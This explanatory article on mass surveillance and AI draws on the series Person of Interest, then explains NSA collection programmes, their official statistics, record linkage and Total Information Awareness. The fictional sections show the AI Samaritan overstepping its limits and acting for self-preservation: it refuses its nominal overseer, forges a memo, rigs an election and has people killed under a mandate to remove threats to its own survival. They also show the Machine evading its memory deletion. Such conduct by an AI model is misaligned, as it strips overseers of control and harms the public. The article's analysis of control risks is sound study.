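# Mass surveillance joined to autonomous AI, and who could check it

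## Samaritan and the parts of a surveillance system

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data about large populations without suspicion of any particular person. States use intercepted communications, location records and personal data bought from commercial brokers, although people dispute whether using bought data or gathering foreign intelligence counts as mass surveillance. For decades agencies could gather far more than their staff could read. Artificial intelligence (AI) removes much of that limit, because software can now read a message and draw conclusions from it, and some software can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. A system that combined these abilities would gather records on everyone, interpret them and act on the result.

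The television series *Person of Interest* depicts such a system in detail. The American science-fiction crime drama, created by Jonathan Nolan, ran on CBS for 103 episodes from September 2011 to June 2016. Its plot centers on two rival AI systems, the Machine and Samaritan, which read much the same data but differ in who can question them and in who takes orders from whom.

### The Machine

In the story, US agencies gain the right to read emails and monitor calls after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then need a way to find terrorists in the material. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, and his partner Nathan Ingram build the Machine to do this and sell it to the government for a dollar. It uses calls, emails, camera footage, satellite positions and payments to predict planned acts of violence.

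The Machine produces a Social Security number, the identifier that the US government issues for pensions and taxes. The number comes without a date, a place or any evidence, and it does not show whether the person will commit the crime or suffer it. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan-written account that follows the episodes closely, the number appears in an ordinary report of the FBI or of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The report does not show where the number came from, and officials, some of whom call the source "Research", have to find out the rest themselves. Numbers linked to terrorism count as "relevant" and go to the government, while the Machine deletes those linked to ordinary murders, which count as "irrelevant", every midnight.

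Government officials cannot look up what the Machine holds on a person. Finch allowed no remote access, and only someone at the hardware can alter the system, except in the response to a cyber-attack. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, he also encrypted the operating system and handed over no plans or documentation, so officials can do little except supply data and wait for numbers.

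Nolan explained the design in October 2013, in Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. He had based much of the Machine on Total Information Awareness, a real Pentagon research programme under Admiral John Poindexter, and had asked himself how to build such a system without someone using it against political rivals or to sort Americans by their opinions. A black box seemed the simplest answer. He compared it to Gmail, whose users accepted that software scanned their mail for advertising because Google promised that no human would read it. Nolan comes close to the comparison's weakness when he notes that the mail stays on a server, and that whoever holds office three presidents later may still have access to it. Deletion protects the Machine's subjects from that later access, a protection Gmail did not offer.

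Even in the story, the black box keeps officials out for years but does much less to stop insiders or the Machine itself. Ingram adds a back door before the handover, without telling Finch, because he cannot bear to let the "irrelevant" victims die. After Ingram's death, Finch uses the back door to receive the victims' numbers and sends John Reese, a former CIA officer, to help them. A hostile firm plants a virus that forces a hard reset, after which whoever answers a particular payphone gets full control of the Machine for 24 hours. The Machine gets around the nightly deletion of its memory by setting up a company whose employees type its encrypted memories back in each day. In the fifth season, Finch rebuilds it as an open system that his team can question directly, and later closes it again.

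### Samaritan

Arthur Claypool, an NSA engineer and old classmate of Finch's, built Samaritan as a competing project. The government closed it in 2005, citing civil liberties, but according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, the real reason was that officials had learned the Machine worked. Claypool kept two backup drives, which were stolen by Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm run by John Greer, a former British spy.

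Claypool designed Samaritan to answer its operators. They can name a target and receive the person's identity, current location and phone identifier, along with conclusions and a recommended course of action. Samaritan also labels people as "threats" if they work against its aims, "deviants" if they depart from social norms, and "assets" if they work for it.

The software is of little use to Greer without the government's data. To get that data, Decima bribes a congressman with insider stock tips for his help with legislation, and Greer offers Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees the government's programme, a 24-hour trial of Samaritan. During the trial, it receives the NSA's feeds for New York and locates several dozen terrorists within four hours. Greer has also secretly set it to hunt for Finch.

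Samaritan's feeds stop when its one-day test ends, and Greer stages an attack to get them back. Years earlier he had secretly founded Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group, and recruited its leader anonymously, so its members sincerely believed in their cause. Before the test, Vigilance had leaked documents about the Machine, and the embarrassed government had ordered the Machine shut down, which left an opening for a replacement. Now Vigilance kidnaps several officials and puts them on trial, and Decima bombs the building where the trial took place. Garrison sees the explosion and authorises Greer to switch Samaritan on. Police kill Vigilance's members as Samaritan identifies them.

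The chain of command reverses when Samaritan asks for instructions and Greer replies, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" He had already told Finch that he never intended to control it. The programme's supposed head, a woman known only as Control, still believes she runs it. When she asks for the contents of a suspect's laptop, Samaritan refuses. Later she discovers a memo that Samaritan has forged in her name. She asks Garrison to shut the system down, but he refuses, and Greer's men take her away. By then Samaritan has rigged an election for governor, set off a stock-market crash and had people killed. No one has an off switch, and Finch finally destroys Samaritan with a computer virus that also destroys the original Machine and does great damage to computers everywhere.

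### Five working parts

Both systems involve the same five jobs. They collect data, join the records that belong to one person, analyse the result, and lead to some action, and somebody or something commands the whole. Intelligence agencies call the joining step *fusion*, which makes separately held datasets searchable as one.

| Part | The Machine | Samaritan | What the writers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
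| Collection | Takes in calls, mail, camera footage, positions and payments | Takes in the same kinds of data once Garrison opens the feeds | One system can receive every important source, live, and nobody who holds the data refuses to supply it |
| Joining | Ties the records to one Social Security number | Adds medical history, media habits and usual routes | Every record lands in the right person's file |
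| Analysis | Predicts violence and separates terrorism from ordinary crime | Also rates people as threats, deviants or assets | Behaviour gives away intention, and software reads it almost without error |
| Action | Passes on a number, which people then investigate | Recommends a response, sends its own operatives and manipulates police, markets and elections | Enough people carry out instructions without asking for the reasons |
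| Command | Finch's code fixes the purpose, and officials cannot change it | Greer gives the orders, then leaves them to Samaritan | One or two people can hold the whole system, and no institution can take it back |

The systems hardly differ in collection. Samaritan is much worse because of how it acts and how it is commanded. Collection still matters, since Greer's whole plot depends on it. He has the code and the hardware, but he needs permission from one man, a frightened senator, before Samaritan can receive any feeds beyond its trial. Whoever controls the feeds can block everything that depends on them.

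Nolan said during the third season that the invasion of civil liberties was real and that the Machine's accuracy was invented. He told Smithsonian magazine in 2013 that a machine would have to be at least as smart as a person to deduce a person's motives, which he thought was a long way off. The plots fit his account, since the systems nearly always fail because of sabotage or damage. A virus makes the Machine issue its numbers too late. After it is rebuilt, it loses its sense of time, classes Finch's own team as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Samaritan cannot see seven people because Finch's allies smuggled doctored servers into its data centre. The show rarely depicts the ordinary kind of mistake, the *false positive*, in which a system flags a person who lacks the trait it looks for. A real system would produce false positives in normal operation, without any tampering.

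### Three dangers under one name

Someone who warns of "a real Samaritan" could mean any of three things, and they call for different remedies.

One risk is that officials misuse a system that does what they tell it. In the series, this happens even with the Machine. A secret government unit receives the number of Owen Matthews, a witness whom US marshals are escorting on a flight, and tries to kill him because his testimony would embarrass the state. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the unit misread the number, and the Machine had flagged Matthews because an assassin planned to crash the whole plane. Giving officials only a number limits what they can learn, but it doesn't stop them from doing something terrible with it. The usual remedies are legal limits, records of who searched for what, and courts that review those records.

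Another danger is capture, in which a small group with no rightful claim takes over the system. Greer needs stolen drives, a corrupt congressman, one senator and a bomb to take over Samaritan. Rules for honest officials do little against him, but dividing control so that no single person could open the feeds would have stopped him.

The danger most specific to Samaritan is that a system pursues aims nobody gave it. The Person of Interest Wiki lists two mandates, to eliminate threats to national security and threats to Samaritan's own survival, and a separate class of "primary operations" that fall under neither. This danger requires a technical remedy that lets engineers find out what the system is doing and stop it.

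These remedies can conflict. Perfect obedience would stop a system from pursuing its own aims, but it would also make the system more worth seizing for someone like Greer and more useful to a bad official. A system that refused some orders would hinder both of them, but someone would have to trust its refusals, which is roughly the bet Finch makes. The dangers are also hard to tell apart from outside. A bystander who watched the police shoot the members of Vigilance could not have known whether an official, Greer or Samaritan had picked the targets.

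### Terms from law and computing

The real debate has a vocabulary that the series mostly doesn't use. One invented family can illustrate nearly all of it. Anna, a nurse in Ohio, often writes to and phones her cousin Rui in Lisbon, whom the NSA suspects of brokering missile parts.

*Metadata* is data about a communication, such as the fact that Anna's phone called Rui's at ten past nine, for twelve minutes. *Content* is what they said. Metadata alone can reveal private facts. If someone calls a cancer clinic repeatedly for a month and then calls an undertaker, an observer can infer that a patient has probably died without knowing what was said.

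In surveillance law, *US person* mainly means a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. Anna, who was born in Ohio, is a US person, but Rui and the Portuguese student on a temporary visa in the flat below Anna's are not.

The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* of 1978 (FISA) is the main US statute on intelligence surveillance, and a secret federal court, the *FISA Court*, approves surveillance under it. If the FBI believed that Anna herself was working for a foreign power and wanted to read her mail, it would ask that court for an order against her. Rui has less protection. *Section 702*, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US companies without individual warrants. His American email provider therefore has to hand over his messages even though no judge has considered his case.

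Anna's letters to Rui come with them. This is *incidental collection*, in which an agency acquires someone's communications because she was in contact with a target. Despite the name, it is expected, because everyone involved knows that targets write to people.

A *query* is a search of data that the agency already has. Suppose that, months later, an analyst searches the collected mail for Anna's address. The agency intercepts nothing new, but the analyst is now using mail collected on Rui to learn about Anna. Under Section 702, the analyst must justify and log a search for a US person. *Minimisation* is the set of rules on how long the agency may keep such data and who may see or share them. A report on Rui might say "a US person" in place of Anna's name, and her messages would have a deletion date.

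*Executive Order 12333* is the presidential order that governs intelligence collection outside FISA, mostly abroad and without court approval. If the NSA picks up Rui's phone call with Anna from a cable outside the United States, it may be working under this order. *Commercially available information* is personal data that an agency buys from brokers instead of compelling a company to hand it over, such as the location history a weather app gathered from Anna's phone.

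A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise and draw inferences from unstructured material. Given ten years of Anna's mail, it could write a page on her debts, health and politics, including things she never stated directly. An *AI agent* pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as databases and networks, usually with an LLM choosing the next step. If asked to find out who paid for Rui's last flight, an agent might search the mail for a booking, match the card number to a bank record, find Anna's name on the account and open a file on her before any person had looked at the case.

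## How the NSA collects and searches communications

The NSA's collection under FISA is partly public because a court approves its procedures and the government publishes yearly counts. Much of what outsiders know about the NSA's work under Executive Order 12333 comes from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. FISA collection is easier to follow, and an email from Rui to Anna passes through nearly every stage of it.

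### One email under Section 702

Before the NSA can collect Rui's mail, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence must send the FISA Court a certification, which they renew every year. It describes a category of foreign intelligence and comes with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching their messages. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the director's office (ODNI), lists four categories the court has approved: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. Rui's missile parts would probably fall under weapons. The judges rule on the category and the procedures without deciding whether Rui can be targeted.

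An NSA analyst then picks a *selector*, an identifier such as an email address or a phone number. The analyst must write down facts that make it reasonable to believe that its user is a foreigner outside the United States and that it is likely to yield intelligence in an approved category. Rui's phone number would need a separate decision. The Justice Department reviews all of the NSA's choices, but only afterward.

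If Rui has an account with an American provider, the government sends the company the selector and a directive, which is a legal order to assist. The company must hand over messages to and from that address, so the NSA gets Rui's email to Anna and any reply she sends. People usually call this *PRISM*. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent, bipartisan agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) corrects early press coverage, explaining that PRISM is the database in which the government compiles the messages. Officials have since used "PRISM collection" for the whole arrangement with the providers.

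Suppose instead that Rui uses a Portuguese provider. No American company holds his mailbox, but his email still has to cross American networks to reach Anna, and *upstream* collection can intercept it on the way. The companies that run the internet's backbone, its main high-capacity cables and switches, must help the NSA filter passing traffic for the selector, and the NSA keeps what matches. Until 2017 it also kept messages that merely mentioned a selector, so an email between two people who didn't know Rui could have ended up in its files if it quoted his address. The NSA stopped doing this after it told the court that analysts had broken the rules for searching the results.

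The email is now stored *unminimised*, meaning that nobody has yet removed information about Americans. The NSA's rules generally let it keep such mail for up to five years. The CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) also receive unminimised material, and each agency may search only its own holdings. The FBI gets the smallest share because it may receive data only on targets relevant to a full national security investigation it already has open. In 2025, such targets made up 3.02 percent of all targets, or roughly 10,600. The FBI would therefore have Anna's email only if Rui is relevant to one of those investigations.

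If an NSA analyst later wants to search the content of messages for Anna's address, the agency's lawyers must first approve it as a search term. An FBI agent must write a justification before searching. Both need a specific factual reason to expect the search to return foreign intelligence. What legally counts as a query is itself disputed. ODNI points out that a search can also help the person it concerns, for example by quickly clearing an innocent traveller who shares a name and similar travel patterns with a terrorist.

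If the NSA writes a report based on the email, it doesn't always hide Anna's name. Of the 4,043 reports from 2025 that referred to US persons, 2,000 openly named at least one. Officials at other agencies can also ask for a hidden name if they need it to understand the report. The NSA released 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers trying to get into critical infrastructure. Some of the released identities may belong to companies, which can also be US persons.

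### What the official numbers count

The table shows the main Section 702 figures from ODNI's report on 2025. For comparison, the last row covers the older parts of FISA, under which a judge must find probable cause for each target.

| Official count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person search terms for message content (NSA, CIA and NCTC) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
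| US-person searches of metadata alone (NSA) | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| US-person search terms (FBI, years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Targets under individual probable-cause orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |

The number of Section 702 targets rose by 20 percent in a year, to nearly 350,000. This estimate may be too high, because the agencies count two addresses as two targets until they learn that one person uses both. As ODNI stresses, Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, since somebody has to justify each selector. But the targets write to many people, and the figures don't include the Americans whose messages are collected along with theirs. Whether "mass surveillance" is the right term depends largely on whether one looks at how the agencies choose targets or at what they end up storing.

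The search figures use different units, so they can't be meaningfully added together. If analysts search the content of messages for Anna's address fifteen times, the NSA counts one search term, but if they search metadata for her phone number fifteen times, it counts fifteen searches. Anna may also account for several terms, such as her name, her passport number and two email addresses. The FBI sometimes runs searches in batches, and if one of fifty terms in a batch belongs to a US person, it counts all fifty as searches for US persons.

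The FBI's count of search terms has still fallen sharply since 2022, at least by the FBI's own method of counting. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* puts the 2022 figure at 119,383, which makes the drop to 2025 about 94 percent. ODNI attributes the drop to tighter technical controls and more cautious staff. It calls the latest rise slight, though it was 34 percent. About 3,900 of the FBI's terms in 2025 concerned someone it was investigating, while 786 served mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim.

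These counts depend on the agencies logging their searches. In March 2026 the FISA Court objected to filters that let analysts pull Americans' messages out of intercepted data without the approvals, justifications or records the law requires, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of collection, and the government has not released the ruling. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary sharply critical of the programme, argues that the annual counts leave out such searches. If so, the published figures for US persons are too low, and nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

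Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026. Collection continues because the court's existing orders run until 17 March 2027, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has since testified that the lapse did not substantially reduce the number of foreign communications collected. He still wants a renewal soon because he fears internet companies will start refusing to comply. PRISM cannot work without those companies, so they have some of the power over the feeds that a single senator has in *Person of Interest*.

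### Telephone records and contact chaining

In the bulk telephone-records programme, the NSA collected records before choosing a target, the reverse of the order under Section 702. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the government demand business records that were relevant to an investigation. According to PCLOB, the FISA Court accepted the argument from 2006 that this covered phone companies' call records in bulk. Companies then supplied metadata, but no content, for the calls of most Americans, including purely domestic calls, under orders that the court renewed about every ninety days.

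Analysts had to begin each search of these records with a *seed*, a phone number for which one of 22 designated NSA officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. They could then follow calls outwards from the seed, which the NSA calls *contact chaining*. The first hop takes in every number in contact with the seed, the second takes in every number in contact with those, and the third takes in every number in contact with the second group.

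The totals grow very fast. Suppose that each number has 75 contacts that the chain has not yet reached. After *h* hops the newest layer then holds 75 to the power *h*:

- First hop: 75 numbers
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

Nearly 99 percent of the people a three-hop search reaches are in the third layer. They called someone who called someone who called the suspect, and most would not know the suspect existed. The assumption of 75 *new* contacts is probably too high for ordinary phones, because friends' contacts tend to overlap. Busy numbers, such as those of a pizza shop or a voicemail service, raise the count by linking thousands of strangers, so the NSA tried to remove them.

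The NSA has said that it searched from fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumption, and with no overlap between chains, 300 seeds would reach about 128 million numbers. The results went into a separate database, the *corporate store*, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again. The suspicion test was reasonably strict about seeds but gave very little protection to everyone else in the chain.

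In January 2014, President Obama limited chaining to two hops and required the FISA Court to approve seeds except in emergencies. Assuming 75 contacts per number, the two-hop limit removes 421,875 of the 427,575 numbers. That month the board concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court also held the bulk collection unlawful. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, and bulk collection ended that November.

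A smaller programme took its place. Phone companies kept the records and gave the NSA only those within two hops of a seed that the court had approved. Orders on 40 targets in 2017 still brought in more than 534 million call records, including many duplicates. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting the records it had gathered under the new law, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. PCLOB notes that it kept a very small number that finished reports had cited. The NSA stopped collecting altogether in early 2019. Its reasons, quoted by PCLOB, included the programme's "relative intelligence value", its costs and problems with the accuracy of the data. The programme's legal authority expired on 15 March 2020.

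### Searching and recording abroad

XKEYSCORE is a search system for internet traffic that the NSA has intercepted around the world. The fullest public description comes from a set of 2008 NSA slides, which the Guardian published in July 2013. According to the slides, servers at about 150 sites held a rolling copy of passing traffic. They kept content for only a few days and metadata for about thirty, because there was too much to store for longer. Analysts sent searches to the sites and could save useful results in a longer-term database.

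Unlike under Section 702, an analyst does not need a selector. One slide describes how to find a target who speaks German but is in Pakistan. Others describe looking for people who use encryption or whose web searches seem suspicious. Searches like these can find people nobody has named yet. But the first would also return German engineers, aid workers and tourists, and somebody has to tell them apart from the target.

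NSA officials have confirmed that they use XKEYSCORE for foreign intelligence. They said at the time that only staff who needed the system had access and that supervisors could audit every search. The slides do show a form on which analysts had to enter a justification. But no court approves the targets or the search rules for traffic that the NSA collects abroad under Executive Order 12333.

*SOMALGET* captured nearly every mobile call to, from and within the Bahamas and stored the audio for a rolling 30 days, according to NSA documents that The Intercept published in May 2014. An analyst who learned of a suspicious number could therefore listen to calls made up to 30 days earlier, before anyone had reason to suspect the caller. An order against a named person cannot provide those earlier calls, because it takes effect only after someone has a suspect. The documents describe the program's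 main uses in the Bahamas as investigating drug trafficking and people smuggling. It would also have recorded the calls of Americans on holiday there who used the local mobile network.

The NSA has not confirmed any of this, and outsiders do not know whether SOMALGET still runs. The public evidence for the five programmes varies a good deal in quality:

| Programme | What officials have confirmed | What rests on leaked documents |
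|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Providers must hand over targets' messages under Section 702, with the FISA Court approving the procedures | The slides that name particular companies and give the dates they joined |
| Upstream | Backbone companies must help filter traffic for selectors | Most details about particular companies and cable sites |
| Telephone records | Bulk collection, three-hop chaining and the later limits | Very little now, since officials have declassified the main orders and rules |
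| XKEYSCORE | The system exists and serves foreign intelligence | The kinds of search, the storage times and the number of sites |
| SOMALGET | Nothing specific | The entire account, including the Bahamas and the 30 days |

### What the programmes have achieved

The government argues for Section 702 largely by showing how much reporting depends on it. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports that it contributed 53 to 95 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on subjects such as Russia, Iran, China and cyber threats. These figures measure how often the FBI uses the material, not what it would have missed without it, and a report that confirms something already known counts as much as one that reveals a plot.

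Individual cases are better evidence. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan under Section 702 when someone in the United States wrote to it for advice on making explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, a Colorado resident who was preparing to bomb the New York subway. The NSA obtained Zazi's email through incidental collection, so defenders of the programme do not regard such collection as just an unfortunate side effect.

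The board reviewed Section 702 in July 2014 with access to classified files and judged it valuable. It knew of about 30 cases in which the programme had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot. A later board reviewed the programme again in 2023. All five members agreed that it was valuable but had serious questions about its reach into Americans' lives, The Washington Times (2023) reported. They disagreed about searching communications collected from foreigners for information about Americans. The final report's main recommendation was that agencies should go to a court before making such searches, and two members refused to sign it.

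The board had reached a very different verdict on the telephone records programme in January 2014, when it recommended that the government end it. It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found one case in which the records had arguably helped to identify a previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a militant group in Somalia. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the board thought that the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

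Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, explained their disagreements in separate statements that PCLOB printed with the report. They thought that asking whether the records had stopped a plot was too narrow a test. If a quick search shows that a foreign suspect has no contacts in the United States, investigators can spend their time on something else. The majority accepted that the records had some use of this kind, but doubted that it justified holding nearly everyone's records when investigators could usually get a suspect's records from the phone company with an ordinary legal demand.

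The results of the smaller programme that followed gave little support to the dissenters' case. The board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had given the FBI information it did not already have only twice. One of those instances led to an investigation.

The verdicts differ partly because the programmes collected different things. Section 702 gives analysts the content of messages and calls from people they have chosen, which can reveal a plotter like Zazi. The telephone programme gave them lists of numbers, mostly belonging to people of no interest, and the FBI had other ways to get the same list for a known suspect. Outsiders cannot check the classified cases behind either verdict, and the agencies helped choose which ones the board saw. But the same five people reached both verdicts within six months from the same kind of evidence, and their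 willingness to call one programme nearly useless makes them more believable when they call the other valuable.

Nothing comparable is public for the programmes outside FISA. The 2008 slides credit XKEYSCORE with the capture of 300 terrorists, but the figure is the NSA's own and comes from what was essentially a training presentation. The board completed a review of XKEYSCORE in 2020 and classified the review. The only accounts of SOMALGET's successes are the NSA's own internal ones.

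## How separate records are joined into one file per person

The NSA chooses its targets by phone number and email address, but an official who wants a file on Anna has to know which numbers and addresses are hers. Her tax return, payslips and phone location history may be stored in three places under different identifiers. Statisticians call matching such records *record linkage*. Statistical offices do it routinely, and intelligence agencies face the same difficulties with records that nobody designed to be matched.

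### Matching two records

Records are easiest to join when they share an identifier. If two databases both contain Social Security numbers, a computer can join the records whose numbers match. But one mistyped digit will leave the same person with two files, and if a man gives his employer his cousin's number, his job will appear in the cousin's file. Phone numbers cause similar errors when couples share them or when a company reissues an old one.

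Many files have no reliable identifying number in common, so the computer has to compare names, dates and addresses. The usual method comes from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter, and the 2020 review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* treats it as the most widely used. For each field, an analyst estimates how often the observed result, such as matching birth dates, would occur if two records belonged to the same person, and how often it would occur if they belonged to different people. Dividing the first estimate by the second shows how strongly that field favours a match.

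Suppose a tax file lists Anna Duarte, born on 12 May 1986, and a health insurer's file lists Ana Duarte, born on 5 December 1986. A clerk may have dropped a letter and swapped the day and month, or the records may belong to two different women. The frequencies below are invented.

| Field | Result | Same person | Two strangers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 95% | 0.05% | 1,900 |
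| ZIP code | Agrees | 80% | 0.1% | 800 |
| Birth year | Agrees | 98% | 1.4% | 70 |
| First name | Differs | 10% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| Day and month | Differ | 5% | 99.7% | 0.05 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 532,000 to one in favour of a match. But if both files cover the same million people, the odds before the comparison were a million to one against any particular insurance record being Anna's. Combining the two figures gives a chance of about 35 percent that the record is hers. With files of 300 million people, the same confidence would require evidence 300 times as strong, because 300 times as many strangers could match by accident.

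Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The computer links pairs of records that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one. A person reviews the pairs in between, which probably include the two Duartes. The process can make two errors: merging two people's records or splitting one person's records between files. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), Fellegi and Sunter's rule sends as few pairs as possible to the reviewer for any chosen rates of these errors. If an agency has no staff to review the middle group and uses a single threshold, lowering it splits fewer people's records but merges more strangers' records.

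In practice, the method usually treats the fields as independent, so it counts a surname, birthday and address shared by twin sisters as overwhelming evidence that their records belong to one woman. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out that it also judges each pair of records separately, so it can link one tax record to several insurance records. A common remedy, which *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) describes, is to link the best-scoring pair, remove both records from the pool and repeat. But if an early link is wrong, the records in it can no longer be linked to their correct matches.

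Two files of a million records each contain a trillion possible pairs, too many to compare, so programmers use *blocking*, which compares only records that already agree on something, such as the birth year. If the insurer had typed 1968 for 1986, the computer would never have compared the two Duarte records. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) notes that these lost matches are hard to count because there are too many uncompared pairs to check.

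A split file can hide what an investigator is looking for, and a merged one can make an innocent person look suspicious. One wrong merge also tends to cause more, because once a stranger's phone number is in Anna's file, the computer can use it to attach the stranger's other records.

### From a nameless phone to a name

Location data needs an extra step because it often comes without a name. Suppose a broker sells the history that a weather app gathered from Anna's phone, with a random advertising number, times and coordinates. An analyst could proceed like this:

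1. Between midnight and five the phone nearly always rests at one small apartment building, which is probably its owner's home.
2. Four days a week, for months, it spends twelve hours at a hospital across town. Patients and visitors rarely keep such hours, so the owner probably works there.
3. A purchased address list shows twelve adults in the building.
4. Of the twelve, Anna's name also appears in a list of the hospital's nurses.

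If one local adult in 200 works at the hospital, there is about a 95 percent chance that none of her eleven neighbours works there. The analyst has now put a name to the trace by combining datasets, none of which was enough alone. That name is now linked to every clinic, church and friend's house that the phone has visited.

This matching can easily go wrong. If Anna worked nights, a simple rule would put her home at the hospital. Coordinates rarely show which floor a phone is on, so the phone might instead belong to the student in the flat below, who is on a placement at the same hospital and missing from the list of nurses. Anna's file would then contain the student's movements, including a flight home to Lisbon at Christmas, and an analyst who already knew about Rui might take that flight seriously.

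### Total Information Awareness

John Poindexter, whose programme was Nolan's model for the Machine, wanted to link records in this way across much of modern life. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser, and by 2001 he was working for a contractor on software to predict terrorist attacks. Five weeks after the September 11 attacks, he pitched the idea to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under the title "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). DARPA gave him an office in January 2002.

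*Overview of the Information Awareness Office* (Poindexter, 2002) proposed looking for terrorists' traces among everyone's ordinary transactions, because terrorists have to travel, rent rooms and buy things. One project, Genisys, would develop ways to treat databases around the world as though they were one, and was also supposed to protect innocent people's privacy. Another, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, would search for connections between people, places and events. The office tested some of its tools on invented transactions, with a team playing the terrorists. But it also ran a classified network on which intelligence agencies used real data. Interrogators at Guantánamo Bay used the network's tools to find links among detainees' statements.

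The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, written for Congress in March 2003, raised the problem of dirty data. Large databases always contain errors, and linking them could compound those errors. The report also gave an example in which a million records included 5,000 terrorists, and software flagged 30 percent of the terrorists and 30 percent of everybody else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists. The example is a poor one, because software that flags both groups at the same rate does no better than choosing records at random. But even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, investigators would check 9,950 innocent people to find the same 1,500 terrorists. The government had also dismissed the figure of 5,000 terrorists as too high.

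The programme ended more for political reasons than statistical ones. In late 2002 the columnist William Safire attacked it in the New York Times and reminded readers that Poindexter had run the secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. An appeals court had overturned Poindexter's convictions over the affair. Early in 2003 Congress demanded a report on the programme's cost, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. That July the press revealed that the office was also studying a market in which traders would bet on terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon forced Poindexter out. Congress closed his office in September, before anyone had shown whether the full system could find a terrorist.

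However, Congress made a large exception to the funding ban for counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). The agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. As worded, the restriction did not protect permanent residents, although surveillance law otherwise treats them as US persons.

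The surviving projects went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office inside NSA headquarters. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) cites people who knew the contracts as saying that these included some of the 18 link-discovery projects. It also quotes a critic who called the whole congressional action "a shell game". *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) relays a National Journal report that the core architecture continued as "Basketball". The test network, which had 320 users by August 2003, also continued under a new name.

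Government Executive reported that the new managers ended a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protection and abandoned the audit trails, which would have kept a permanent record of any abuse. The outcry over privacy had closed the public programme, but its secret successor had fewer safeguards. The successor may not have worked well. NSA researchers had earlier tried the programme's tools on their own data, and the tools crashed under the volume.

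### What agencies buy and what they join

Poindexter's researchers would have needed access to companies' records. Agencies can now simply buy a good deal of what he wanted, and they maintain that a purchase needs no warrant. The Defense Department admits to being a customer but has not disclosed how much it buys. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an analysis critical of the practice, collects what journalists and members of Congress have found:

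- US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including phones inside the United States.
- Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In some cases it included people's browsing history and even the contents of messages.

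These reports show that the purchases happened, but they reveal little about how many Americans the data covers or what analysts did with it. For example, a prayer app's download count does not show how many people's movements the military examined.

Palantir, an American software company, sells platforms that join data from many sources. Intelligence agencies have used tools such as its Gotham platform to combine location, financial and social media records and work out a person's routines and contacts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used another Palantir product, FALCON-SA, to link government records with commercial ones and find connections its staff had not known about. According to Just Security, such platforms typically relied on shared identifiers like names and phone numbers. A common name or a shared phone can therefore cause the errors described above.

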